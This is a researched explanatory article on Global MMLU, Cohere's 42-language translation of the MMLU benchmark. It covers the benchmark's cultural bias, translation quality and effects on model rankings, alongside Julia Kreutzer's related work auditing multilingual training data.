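# Global MMLU and Julia Kreutzer's work on cultural and linguistic bias in AI evaluation

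## Before December 2024: English exams translated for the world, and Kreutzer's early work on data quality

Global MMLU is a multiple-choice exam for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It covers 42 languages, and developers use it to compare a model's abilities across them. A team led from the research lab of the AI company Cohere released it in December 2024. In the accompanying paper, *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) objected to developers' common practice of translating an English exam and then reading the scores as if someone had written an exam for each language. They found that 28% of the English questions they sampled required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge, most of it Western.

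Julia Kreutzer, a researcher at the same lab, did not write that paper, but she has worked on related problems since before the exam existed. She first studied the quality of multilingual training text and more recently how researchers test multilingual models.

### The English exam and its translations

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the English original, MMLU, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online material, and 14,079 of them make up the test set. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Many come from practice material for American exams, such as the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, or resemble the Advanced Placement tests that American high-school students take.

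Every question has four options, A to D. The tester gives the model a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, the new question, and then the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the tester compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and counts the most likely one as the model's answer. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Some companies do not let outsiders see the probabilities, so testers ask those models to write a letter and grade that instead.

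Random guessing scores about 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9%, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 90%. There is no partial credit, so a model that gives B a probability of 31% and C 30% earns the full point if B is correct and nothing if C is. When the probabilities are this close, slightly odd wording can change the model's answer.

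A developer who wanted to know how well a model worked in Telugu or Swahili could have commissioned a new exam, but that is expensive and makes scores hard to compare across languages. If a model scores 80% on an English exam and 60% on a separate Telugu one, the Telugu questions may simply be harder. Translating a single exam gives every language the same questions, which makes the scores comparable as long as translation doesn't change how difficult each question is.

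When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it translated all of MMLU with Microsoft's Azure Translate. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the company chose an outside system in case GPT-4 performed unusually on its own translations. The report acknowledges that the translations were imperfect. Some lost subtle information, which might lower GPT-4's scores, and some left proper nouns in English, which might raise them.

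The same year, Lai and colleagues released a translation of MMLU into 26 languages, from German and Chinese to Nepali and Kannada. They made it with ChatGPT while building Okapi, a set of open models for those languages. Singh and colleagues describe it as the most widely adopted translation of MMLU up to that point.

In September 2024 OpenAI released its own version, MMMLU, in 14 languages. This time it hired professional human translators (Makaryan, 2024, *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages*). VentureBeat noted that MMMLU included Swahili and Yoruba, which AI developers had often neglected.

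Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, still describe machine-translated MMLU as a routine evaluation tool. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) reports on a project in which the EU's Directorate-General for Translation and a network of master's programmes are adapting MMLU for 11 European languages.

### Bad translation and foreign content

Translation can introduce language errors into a question. A better translator can prevent those errors, but even an accurately translated question can ask for something its new readers have little reason to know.

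Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024), in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, describe a translation error that led GPT-4 to a wrong answer. An MMLU question asks which of four artists was an English landscape painter who used tiny touches of colour to capture changing atmospheric effects. The answer is John Constable. Azure Translator turned his name into "Juan Alguacil" (*alguacil* is a Spanish word for a constable) but left the other three names unchanged. GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds, but it answered correctly when the translation kept Constable's name.

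Plaza and colleagues tested how much such errors affect a score by giving GPT-4 1,194 MMLU questions from three subjects, in English and in Spanish. It missed 93 in English and 141 in Azure's Spanish translation. Two experts checked the 69 questions that GPT-4 had got right in English but wrong in the Azure version, and found translation problems in 59. After they corrected these problems, GPT-4 answered 34 of the 69 correctly.

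Taken at face value, that would explain most of the gap between English and Spanish. But the method was biased toward this result. Plaza and colleagues re-ran only questions that the model had failed, so luck on the second attempt could only raise the score, and they did not look for mistranslations that had made a question easier. Spanish is also one of the best-served languages after English. For smaller languages, they expected both more translation errors and more real gaps in the model's knowledge, and they declined to guess which would grow faster.

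More recently, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated that a translation error in a question is associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points on that question, after accounting for flaws already in the English version.

Translationese is harder to spot than a mangled name. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, use the term for the unusual features that distinguish a translated text from one originally written in the language. One source is interference, the tendency of the original's structure to carry over into the translation. In a crude case from the Spanish MMLU, "How many pence make a pound?" became "¿cuántos peniques hacen una libra?", which uses Spanish words with English sentence structure.

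Translationese can make a test easier. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) cites an earlier finding that, in a Chinese-to-English translation contest, the Chinese sentences that were themselves translations were artificially easy to translate and inflated the systems' scores.

Something similar can happen when models answer questions. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) traces this concern back through tests in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Artetxe and colleagues showed in 2020 that translating the two sentences separately reduced the number of words they shared, which left a pattern that models could exploit without understanding either sentence. TyDi QA, a question-answering test from the same year, avoided the problem by collecting its questions directly in each language.

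Even a perfect translation would not remove MMLU's cultural bias. One of its law questions asks whether an encyclopedia salesman can recover damages after he ignores a "No salesmen" sign, drives up to a hermit's house and is injured by a buried explosive charge. MMLU's law material is American, as Singh and colleagues point out, so the answer marked correct follows American law even when the question is asked in Yoruba.

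A model that knows American law in English should also know it in Yoruba, and it is reasonable to test that. But the total score is misleading when read as a measure of how well the model serves Yoruba speakers, most of whom live under Nigerian law. MMMLU's professional translators could avoid mistranslating Constable's name, but they were not allowed to change the legal system in the hermit question.

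Some questions have both faults. One MMLU question is about the meaning of the "American multiplication table", an old phrase for the rapid growth of the US population. Plaza and colleagues tested GPT-4 on two Spanish translations of the question. Both translated the phrase word for word, and GPT-4 answered both incorrectly. The researchers concluded that the phrase has no Spanish equivalent.

### Kreutzer's work before Global MMLU

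Kreutzer came to these problems from machine translation. She did her doctorate at Heidelberg University under Stefan Riezler and defended her thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, in March 2020. It dealt with systems that learn from people's reactions to a translation, whereas the usual method needs a correct translation to copy.

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) examined this using real data from eBay. Users had rated translations from one to five stars, but the ratings were too unreliable to produce a significant improvement. Translation did improve with indirect evidence from a search task, in which people's behaviour showed whether a translation was useful to them.

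After Heidelberg, Kreutzer worked at Google Translate in Montreal and later joined Cohere. Her profile page at Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec, lists her as a Senior Research Scientist at Cohere Labs, which was called Cohere For AI when Global MMLU came out. She is also an associate industry member of Mila.

Kreutzer's most relevant work to translated exams from her Google years is an audit of training data. Developers of multilingual models had come to rely on text that software collects from the web and sorts by language. They judged this text mostly by how well models trained on it performed, and they tested those models mostly in larger languages. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) had people read such text. A journal version followed in 2022.

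The team recruited 51 volunteers, who together were proficient in about 70 languages, and chose five large public collections. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix consist of sentences paired with their supposed translations. OSCAR and mC4 hold plain text, sorted by language. The team sampled 205 corpora, each being one language's share of one collection. They drew 100 random lines from each corpus, or fewer if the corpus was smaller. One volunteer labelled each line as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language, or not language at all.

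In 87 of the 205 corpora, fewer than half of the sampled lines were correct. In 15 there was not a single correct line.

| Collection | Corpora audited | Corpora under 50% correct | Average correct, all languages equal | Average correct, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 44 | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 19 | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 11 | 87% | 99% |
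| mC4 | 48 | 9 | 72% | 93% |

The last two columns largely explain why hardly anyone had complained. English makes up 36% of the sentences in mC4 and is almost free of errors. Anyone who reads a random sample will probably see text in one of a few large languages and find little wrong with it. The quality looks worse when Hawaiian is given the same weight as English, partly because much of the Hawaiian text in mC4 is actually Twi, a language of Ghana.

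Some of the errors look like good data at a glance. One English sentence named Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, and the Dutch sentence given as its translation named Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands.

These percentages are rough. The team concentrated on the smallest languages, so the 205 corpora are not a fair sample of the collections. Only one person read each line, and where no speaker was available, a volunteer used dictionaries and web searches. But the team also told readers to overlook mistakes as long as the overall meaning came through, so the true quality may well be lower than these figures.

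Kreutzer and colleagues used the term "representation washing" for the impression of progress a dataset gives by listing hundreds of languages, whether or not its text is good. They also warned that researchers who use such data as a test may conclude that a language is better served than it is.

Data quality also matters for translated exams like MMLU, because translation systems learn from this kind of text. For 21 languages, the team compared its quality figures with the output of a translation model trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. Translation quality rose with the share of correct lines (a rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and tracked the estimated number of good sentences more closely (0.73). Machine translation is therefore likely to be worst in languages with little digital text, known as low-resource languages. These languages also have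 the fewest exams of their own, so developers working in them have the most reason to use translated ones.

*Global MMLU* cites the audit for the point that automatic data collection tends to make quality problems worse. The paper's first author is Shivalika Singh, and its principal senior advisors are Beyza Ermis and Sara Hooker; all three worked at Cohere For AI at the time. Kreutzer is not listed as an author on the December 2024 version or on the version that Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) presented in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Her own papers on multilingual evaluation began to appear that year.

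## December 2024: which MMLU questions depend on culture, and how model rankings moved

The questions with the hermit's buried explosive and the "American multiplication table" are two of about 14,000 in MMLU. To find out how common such questions are, Singh and colleagues asked people to read a sample of them and mark the ones that need local knowledge. They then ranked 14 models separately on the marked questions and on the rest.

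### Labelling 2,850 questions

The team drew 50 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects, which gave an annotated sample of 2,850. Two hundred paid professionals and volunteers read the questions in English. Each question had at least three readers, and 96.4% had more than three.

Readers decided whether a correct answer depended on cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. Cultural knowledge covers a group's beliefs, customs and art, such as the meaning of the coloured powder at the Hindu festival of Holi. Geographic knowledge covers a region's landmarks, weather, history, laws and units of measurement. Dialect knowledge covers slang and idioms that only some English speakers use, such as "Bob's your uncle". A question got a tag if at least half of its readers chose it. The team called a question culturally sensitive if it had any of these tags and culturally agnostic if it had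 none.

Singh and colleagues give the example of a question that asks which of four statements does not accurately describe voting behaviour in the United States. The false statement is that a registered voter with a GED (an American certificate equivalent to a high-school diploma) is less likely to vote than a high-school dropout. The other three are about age, primary elections and women's turnout since 1980. The guidance for readers used this question to explain that tags can overlap, because voting practices are cultural and the question also names a country.

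Suppose five people read a question, and four choose the geographic tag while two choose the cultural one. The geographic tag passes with 80% and the cultural tag fails with 40%. The question counts as sensitive because only one tag has to pass.

Under this rule, a question with four readers gets a tag if two of them vote for it, so a tie counts as a yes. But if two of five readers choose "cultural" and two others choose "geographic", neither tag reaches half, and the question counts as agnostic even though four of the five readers thought it needed local knowledge.

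The guidance also defined cultural sensitivity broadly. It treated philosophy, including logical fallacies, as cultural knowledge, and the Creative Commons Attribution licence as regional knowledge, although people use that licence all over the world. The paper's example of dialect is an economics question about the opportunity costs of a "Mom & Pop"-owned business. A student who doesn't know this American expression for a small family firm could still pick the right definition of opportunity cost. Some of the sensitive questions therefore mention something local but don't really require knowledge of it.

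### More than a quarter of the sample

By these rules, 792 of the 2,850 questions (28%) are culturally sensitive. Of these, 54.7% need only geographic knowledge, 32.7% only cultural knowledge, 10.6% both, and 0.5% only knowledge of a dialect. Readers also looked for questions whose answers change over time, which made up only 2.4% of the sample.

For each sensitive question, readers recorded which culture or region it was about. Among questions tagged with a single culture, 86.5% are about Western culture, 4.0% about South Asian culture, the next most common, and 1.1% about African culture. The Latin American questions are split among Bolivia, Mexico, Honduras and Peru in proportions consistent with a total of six questions. Among questions tagged with a single region, 64.5% are about North America and 20.4% about Europe, or 84.9% combined.

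In its introduction, Global MMLU describes all of the 28% as requiring knowledge of Western cultures. That overstates the finding, because some of these questions are about places such as India and Iraq. Judging by the tags, about 85% of the sensitive questions are Western, so roughly 24% of the sample needs Western knowledge.

The sensitive questions are very unevenly spread across subjects:

| Subject group | Questions in sample | Sensitive | Share sensitive | Share of all sensitive questions | Share of all agnostic questions |
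|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 950 | 23 | 2.4% | 2.9% | 45.0% |
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68.0% | 55.8% | 10.1% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 34.7% | 26.3% | 19.1% |
| Medical | 350 | 19 | 5.4% | 2.4% | 16.1% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18.0% | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64.0% | 8.1% | 1.8% |

(The paper's text gives 30 sensitive STEM questions, or about 3%, but only the table's figure of 23 fits the total of 792.)

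Every sampled question in world religions and in moral scenarios is culturally sensitive, while 12 subjects, including econometrics and clinical knowledge, have no sensitive questions. The moral scenarios questions are all sensitive because their instructions ask for a judgement by moral standards in the US.

The 28% comes from a sample that weights every subject equally, whereas MMLU's subjects differ greatly in size. Professional law has more than 1,500 questions in the full test, about 11% of the total, but makes up less than 2% of the sample. Moral scenarios has almost 900 questions and is similarly under-represented. Both subjects contain many sensitive questions, so the share of such questions in the full test is probably higher than 28%.

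### How far the labels can be trusted

Singh and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much readers agreed with each other. A score of 1 means that everyone agrees, and 0 means that people agree no more often than they would by chance. Readers showed high agreement in most subjects and complete agreement in anatomy. They disagreed in six subjects, including high-school US history, and disagreed most in moral scenarios.

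The way alpha is calculated may explain why readers appeared to disagree most about a subject in which every question ended up labelled sensitive. Alpha compares the actual disagreement with the amount expected by chance. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the amount expected by chance is very small, so a few dissenters can push the score down to zero or below.

Readers could also discuss unclear cases in a Discord channel. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it makes high agreement weaker evidence than if they had worked alone.

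A bigger uncertainty is what should count as sensitive. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated MMLU and eleven other English tests to build *MUBENCH*, a benchmark in 61 languages. They asked GPT-4o a narrower question about each item, which was whether a cultural difference would definitely change its meaning or correct answer in the target language. GPT-4o flagged about 18,000 of some 874,000 translated MMLU questions, or 2%.

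Even that was far more than human experts would have flagged. Han and colleagues gave experts in 16 languages a sample in which they had deliberately included many flagged items. In Indonesian, GPT-4o had flagged 1,193 of the 2,452 items, and the experts agreed with only 2.3% of those flags. In Chinese, they agreed with 54% of 706 flags. Across all 16 languages, the agreement rate works out at about 13%. In Dutch, experts marked 23% of the items that GPT-4o had flagged and 23% of those it had not, so its flags did not help predict the experts' judgement.

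GPT-4o had gone beyond its instructions and flagged items that merely involved religion or a particular region. Many of those would count as sensitive in Global MMLU, which labels a question sensitive if it needs local knowledge. The experts' low figures therefore don't refute the 28%, but they suggest that most of these questions, like the hermit question, have the same correct answer in every language.

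The gap between 2.3% and 54% also suggests that experts in different languages applied different standards. Global MMLU avoids this by labelling the English question once and copying the label to the other 41 languages. The drawback is that a question about India gets the same "sensitive" label in Hindi as in Yoruba. In their later study, Thellmann and colleagues adapted the labelling scheme and had three native speakers label each of 500 questions across five languages. Their annotators also judged a question's sensitivity separately from the kind of knowledge it needed, whereas Global MMLU derives the sensitivity label from the kind of knowledge.

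### The test of 14 models

The models date from 2024 and included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, open models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and AI Singapore, and four models from Cohere. Much stronger models have replaced them, so the experiment is now mainly of interest for what it shows about the exam.

In each language, Singh and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on the full annotated sample, then on the agnostic questions alone and on the sensitive questions alone. They counted the differences between rankings in two ways. "Rank changes" are the number of models that change place, and "position changes" are the total number of places they move. If the models in fourth and fifth place swap, that makes two rank changes and two position changes.

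| | Models that moved | Total places moved |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic questions, average over languages | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Sensitive questions, average over languages | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Agnostic questions, Chinese | 4 | 4 |
| Sensitive questions, Chinese | 12 | 16 |
| Agnostic questions, English | 4 | 4 |
| Sensitive questions, English | 4 | 4 |

In Chinese, 12 of the 14 models changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions, but only four did on the culturally agnostic ones. In Italian, Japanese and Portuguese, the agnostic questions produced the same ranking as the full sample, while seven to nine models changed rank on the sensitive questions. Singh and colleagues concluded that cultural sensitivity has a significant effect on rankings and recommended that developers report the two scores separately.

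The movements are small in absolute terms. A total of 7.3 places among 14 models is about half a place per model, and turning the whole ranking upside down would take 98. (Averaging the paper's own language-by-language tables gives slightly higher figures for sensitive questions, 6.0 models and 8.0 places, which hardly changes the picture.)

### How much of the movement comes from culture

Singh and colleagues did not compare these shifts with those from a random split of the sample. Simple arithmetic suggests that a random split would also have produced a good part of the contrast.

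The reference sample is 72% agnostic questions and 28% sensitive questions, so a model's score on the full sample is 0.72 times its agnostic score plus 0.28 times its sensitive score. For example, a model that gets 60% on agnostic questions and 70% on sensitive ones gets 62.8% on the full sample, which is 2.8 points above its agnostic score and 7.2 points below its sensitive score.

That ratio, about 2.6 to 1, is the same for every model and has nothing to do with culture. If the team had split the sample at random into parts of these sizes, the smaller part would still have been 2.6 times as far from the reference as the larger part. Ranks don't move in strict proportion to scores, but the smaller part would normally change them more. The sensitive questions moved models about twice as many places as the agnostic ones (7.3 against 3.7).

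Chance also affects scores more in a smaller set. For a model with 60% accuracy, the standard error (the typical error due to which questions happened to be drawn) is 1.7 points on 792 questions and 1.1 points on 2,058. Two models that are a point apart can easily swap places by chance. The team counted every swap, however small the gap, without the kind of significance test that Kreutzer has since recommended.

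The two sets also differ in subject. The sensitive set is 56% humanities and the agnostic set is 45% STEM, so a model that is relatively good at science will fall when the ranking uses only sensitive questions, even if it handles questions about other cultures as well as its rivals do. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B may be an example. It fell three places on sensitive questions in each of Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Spanish. The Chinese company's model may have lost ground even in Chinese because it was weaker on questions about the United States, but it may also have been strongest in the subjects that the sensitive set mostly leaves out.

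The culturally sensitive questions changed the rankings of 4 models in English and 12 in Chinese, even though both versions have the same questions, the same split and the same mix of subjects. Something about the language must matter. Models may recall American facts less reliably in Chinese, or translation may have damaged the sensitive questions more. The models' Chinese scores may also have been closer together, so that small differences were enough to reorder them.

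A fairer experiment would compare the culturally sensitive questions with many random sets of 792 culturally agnostic questions, drawn from the same subjects where possible. If the sensitive questions still changed the model rankings more, culture would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Higher scores on the full set, lower on the balanced one

In the full set, models did better on culturally sensitive questions, even though these need local knowledge, than on culturally agnostic ones. The large open models averaged 66.8% on sensitive questions and 61.6% on agnostic ones, and the small open models averaged 54.8% and 51.3%.

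Singh and colleagues attribute this to the mix of subjects. Comparing the two sets largely means comparing subjects like history with subjects like mathematics, and the models of 2024 generally did better in the humanities and social sciences than in STEM and medicine. Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B, for instance, averaged 66.4% overall but scored lower in most STEM subjects.

Global MMLU Lite, a smaller version with 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions in each language, makes the comparison fairer. The team left out the 14 subjects that had only one kind of question and took five of each kind from the other subjects where it could. History questions about a particular country are now compared with other history questions, and STEM makes up only 11.5% of the set. On this version, models scored lower on the sensitive questions.

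*The Art of Asking* (2025) reports the same pattern in English, German and Spanish for five models trained on differently prepared prompts. All five scored lower on the sensitive questions, by 3.0 to 7.2 percentage points. The model whose training prompts emphasized culture had the smallest gap. But with 200 questions of each kind, each score has a standard error of over 3 points, so the differences between the five gaps may be noise. The five results are also not fully independent, because the models answered the same questions.

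Balancing by subject doesn't remove every difference either. Within accounting, a question about American commercial law may be harder than a question about arithmetic for reasons unrelated to where the law applies. Lite is good evidence that the higher scores in the full set came from the subjects, but weaker evidence about how much difficulty local knowledge adds.

Scores also varied more across languages on sensitive questions than on agnostic ones. The standard deviation was 3.9 points versus 3.2 in high-resource languages, and 6.8 versus 6.4 in low-resource languages. A language's resource level made far more difference to this variation than the type of question did.

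A high score on the culturally sensitive questions does not necessarily show that a model understands many cultures. Of the questions about Western culture, 73.9% require knowledge of the United States and 8% require knowledge of the United Kingdom. The United States also accounts for 89.6% of the North American region tags. The project added no new questions about other cultures, so a model can raise its score on the sensitive questions in any of the 42 languages by learning more about the United States.

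## From 2024 to 2026: the translation into 42 languages and later checks of its quality

The people who labelled MMLU's questions read them only in English. The translations into the other 41 languages come from several sources, and people have checked only part of them.

### From one English exam to 42 languages

Singh and colleagues first ran all of MMLU through Google Translate. They chose it over ChatGPT, which Lai and colleagues had used, partly because earlier comparisons had found Google Translate better than ChatGPT and GPT-4 in low-resource languages. Like OpenAI before them, they also wanted to avoid testing a model on its own translations, because models tend to favour their own output.

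The team compared Google's translations with those of GPT-3.5, the model Lai and colleagues had used, using ChrF++, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation. Google scored higher in every subject, and its scores varied less between languages. However, newer language models had already begun to overtake it in some high-resource languages.

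For Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, the team paid professionals to correct Google's translations. Volunteers did this for 11 other languages, using an online tool that showed them the English question next to the translation. A language needed only 50 questions corrected by volunteers to count in this group. For ten more languages, the team used OpenAI's MMMLU instead of Google's translations. The remaining 16 languages have Google's translations without corrections.

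| Source of the text | Languages | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| English original | English | 14,042 |
| OpenAI's MMMLU | Bengali, Chinese, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Swahili, Yoruba | 140,420 |
| Google Translate with corrections by professionals | Arabic, French, Hindi, Spanish | 56,168 |
| Google Translate with corrections by volunteers | Amharic, Czech, Malay, Persian, Romanian, Russian, Sinhala, Telugu, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese | 154,462 |
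| Google Translate, uncorrected | Dutch, Filipino, Greek, Hausa, Hebrew, Igbo, Kyrgyz, Lithuanian, Malagasy, Nepali, Nyanja, Polish, Serbian, Shona, Somali, Swedish | 224,672 |

That makes 589,764 questions, or 14,042 in each language. (Hendrycks and colleagues counted 14,079 in the original test set, but the version in general use is slightly smaller.)

Editors worked on 15 languages but probably reviewed only about a tenth of the text in them. They made 7,565 edits, which Singh and colleagues give as 36.9% of the samples reviewed, implying about 20,500 reviewed questions. Professionals edited an average of 789 questions per language and volunteers 362. Those averages imply 7,138 edits in total, so the published figures don't quite agree. Singh and colleagues report the edits as shares of the annotated sample of 2,850 questions, so the other 11,192 questions in French, for example, appear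 to be unedited Google Translate output.

Many volunteers edited only one or two questions, and in some languages one or two people did most of the work.

The translations that most needed checking were often left unchecked. By the team's grouping, eight of the 13 low-resource languages have uncorrected machine translations, compared with three of the 18 high-resource ones. Kreutzer's audit of training data gives good reason to expect machine translation to be worst in low-resource languages.

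Nobody corrected the translations for 16 of Global MMLU's 42 languages, but Cohere's website advertises the exam, which Singh and colleagues built, as "human-verified multilingual evaluation at scale". *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of whether models recall cultural knowledge better in the local language, takes its culturally agnostic questions from Global MMLU and calls the translations high quality. Four of the study's 13 languages (Dutch, Greek, Nepali and Polish) are among the 16 uncorrected ones. The researchers hired native speakers to check every question they translated themselves.

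### Global MMLU Lite

Developers who want human-checked text in every language can use Global MMLU Lite. The first version had 15 languages: English, the ten from MMMLU and the four with paid editors. It had 400 questions per language, or 6,000 in total. It is much cheaper to run than the full exam, which has 35 times as many questions per language.

Cohere has since added languages, but its description of the third version is confusing. The company lists Oriya, Hungarian, Tajik, Slovak, Czech and Italian as new, although Italian was in the first version. It also lists 23 languages and 6,000 samples in total, but 23 languages with 400 questions each would make 9,200. The 6,000 may be left over from the first release. When Thellmann and colleagues used Lite for *Gold vs. Translation* in October 2026, it still had 400 questions per language.

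Evaluators also use different sets of languages. Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, the *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, covers 16 languages, the original 15 plus Burmese. Lite now includes Burmese, Oriya, Hungarian, Tajik and Slovak, which are not in the full exam, so it is no longer just an excerpt from it. A model's average score can change with the list of languages, even if the model stays the same.

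### Does human translation raise or lower scores?

Singh and colleagues also tested whether human translation affects scores. They gave models human and machine translations of the culturally sensitive questions in French (a high-resource language), Korean (mid-resource) and Yoruba (low-resource).

In French, models generally scored higher on the human version. In Korean, Cohere's Command R+ and Aya Expanse 32B still did, but the gap was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 32B. In Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o instead scored clearly higher on the machine translation, and Command R+ and Qwen 2.5 32B scored somewhat higher on it.

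Singh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned Yoruba mainly from machine-translated text, so a machine-translated exam more closely resembled their training data. If so, such an exam overstates how well a model handles Yoruba as people write it. But the researchers did not test this explanation, for example by comparing models trained on different amounts of machine-translated Yoruba.

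Aya Expanse 32B's results fit their account poorly. The model scored about the same on both Yoruba versions, which they credit to its strong support for low-resource languages, but Yoruba is not among the 23 languages their appendix lists for it. A model that was mostly guessing would also score about the same on both.

The human versions in the three languages were also made differently. Global MMLU's French text is a corrected version of Google's output, while its Korean and Yoruba texts are separate translations from OpenAI. If the team used these texts, the French comparison measured the benefit of correcting a translation, while the Korean and Yoruba comparisons were between two complete translations.

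The Yoruba result has other possible explanations. Traces of English structure in the machine translation might help a model that is much stronger in English. The human translation might also have been poor. Kreutzer later studied how translation affects evaluation in a round-trip experiment, which translated text into another language and back.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026), a study of how models respond to users' false statements, gives some reason to doubt MMMLU's quality. The study used statements from MMMLU in five languages. The Hindi speakers on the team found that the Hindi read like archaic machine translation and was sometimes ungrammatical, although OpenAI says professional translators produced the text.

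The team then ran a small blind test. For 50 items, Hindi-speaking co-authors chose among MMMLU's text, a new translation by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini's edited version of the MMMLU text. The new translation got 45% of the votes and the edited version 38%, leaving 17% for the original. The team used the new translation in its study.

This doesn't affect Global MMLU's Hindi, which comes from Google Translate and the project's paid editors. But Global MMLU takes its text for ten other languages, including Yoruba, from MMMLU. The researchers kept MMMLU's German, Chinese and Yoruba after cleaning up problems such as inconsistent punctuation. They did not run a similar vote on them, so it is unknown whether the Yoruba has the same faults as the Hindi.

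### Translating questions and answers together

Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, raise a more basic objection, reporting that the Global MMLU team translated questions and answer options separately, so the translator could not make the two fit together. This matters especially in languages such as Ukrainian, where word endings change with a word's gender and its role in the sentence. An answer that completes a sentence can therefore have the wrong ending.

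Missing context can also change an answer's meaning. Many MMLU questions list statements numbered I, II and III, and "Only I" means that only the first is true. In one Ukrainian translation this became "Тільки я", or "Only me". Another error turned a species' long "lifespan" into a long "life cycle", and a third used a word meaning "watery" for an aquatic organism. Yukhymenko and colleagues took these examples from both Global MMLU and Lai and colleagues' version, so the examples do not show how common such errors are in Global MMLU alone.

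They also say that people corrected about 20% of Global MMLU's machine-translated text. That is roughly the annotated sample's share of the whole exam. But judging by the number of edits, people corrected less than 4% of the text in the 15 languages with editors.

Their solution is to have a language model translate each question together with its options several times. For Ukrainian, GPT-4o-mini wrote five candidate translations. A model then ranked them in five rounds, with their order rotated so that each candidate appeared once in every position. The rotation was meant to offset models' tendency to favour candidates in certain positions, but it only partly worked, as the candidate in second position still tended to rank best. Finally, the model received all five again and corrected the winner. The process takes 11 requests per question. For Lithuanian, Greek and Turkish, the team used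 a cheaper method in which the model merges the candidates into one translation.

To compare the results with Global MMLU, Yukhymenko and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge:

| Language | New translation preferred | Draw | Global MMLU preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 62% | 23% | 14% |
| Romanian | 60% | 22% | 19% |
| Lithuanian | 53% | 23% | 25% |

The judge and the translator come from different developers, which reduces the risk that a model favours its own writing. But both are language models, and no native speakers confirmed the result.

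Four small and mid-sized models scored an average of 0.94 percentage points higher on the retranslated MMLU than on existing translations. In Ukrainian, the gains ranged from 0.9 to 2.0 points. Yukhymenko and colleagues take the higher scores as further evidence of better translation, but translationese can raise scores too.

Bulgarian is the most useful check because professional translators produced its older version. Three of the four models scored 0.6 to 1.5 points lower on the new Bulgarian text than on the professional one. Without Bulgarian, the average gain rises to about 1.3 points. If higher scores do mean better translation, the new method beats Google Translate output that had few or no corrections, but not professional translation.

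### What translation errors do to scores

Two other studies from 2026 looked at translation errors on a larger scale. Both used EU20, a collection of five English tests (including MMLU) that Thellmann and colleagues had translated into 20 European languages with the commercial system DeepL.

*Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) looked for both technical faults and language errors. Only 678 of the 280,840 translated MMLU questions had missing text. Three language models marked language errors, and the researchers counted an error if at least two models reported the same type. By this measure, about a third of the MMLU translations had an error. Most were errors of meaning, and the models rated 82% of those as major.

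The same study compared three translations of 2,378 MMLU questions in five languages. It used xCOMET, a program that estimates a translation's quality on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Language | DeepL | ChatGPT (Lai and colleagues) | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Italian | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Romanian | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

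Thellmann and colleagues treat all the Global MMLU text as Google Translate output edited by people, but the German and Italian text comes from MMMLU. Those are the only two languages in which Global MMLU scores higher than ChatGPT. In the other three, where it does use corrected Google text, it comes last. Five languages are too few to prove much, and an automatic score may be higher for literal translations than for natural ones, but the results don't suggest that the corrections made Google's text better than the competing translations.

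The second study, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, measures how much such errors affect evaluation results. In one French MMLU question, "Wrong" became "Faux", which means "false". This turned a question about morality into one about facts, and a model that had answered correctly in English got it wrong in French.

The researchers compared eight models' answers to 651 translated questions from MMLU and two other tests with the same models' answers in English. For questions with an error, they found the drop of 6 to 8 points mentioned earlier. Among questions that a model could answer in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63% of the translated cases, so the researchers estimate an overall loss of about 4.3 points.

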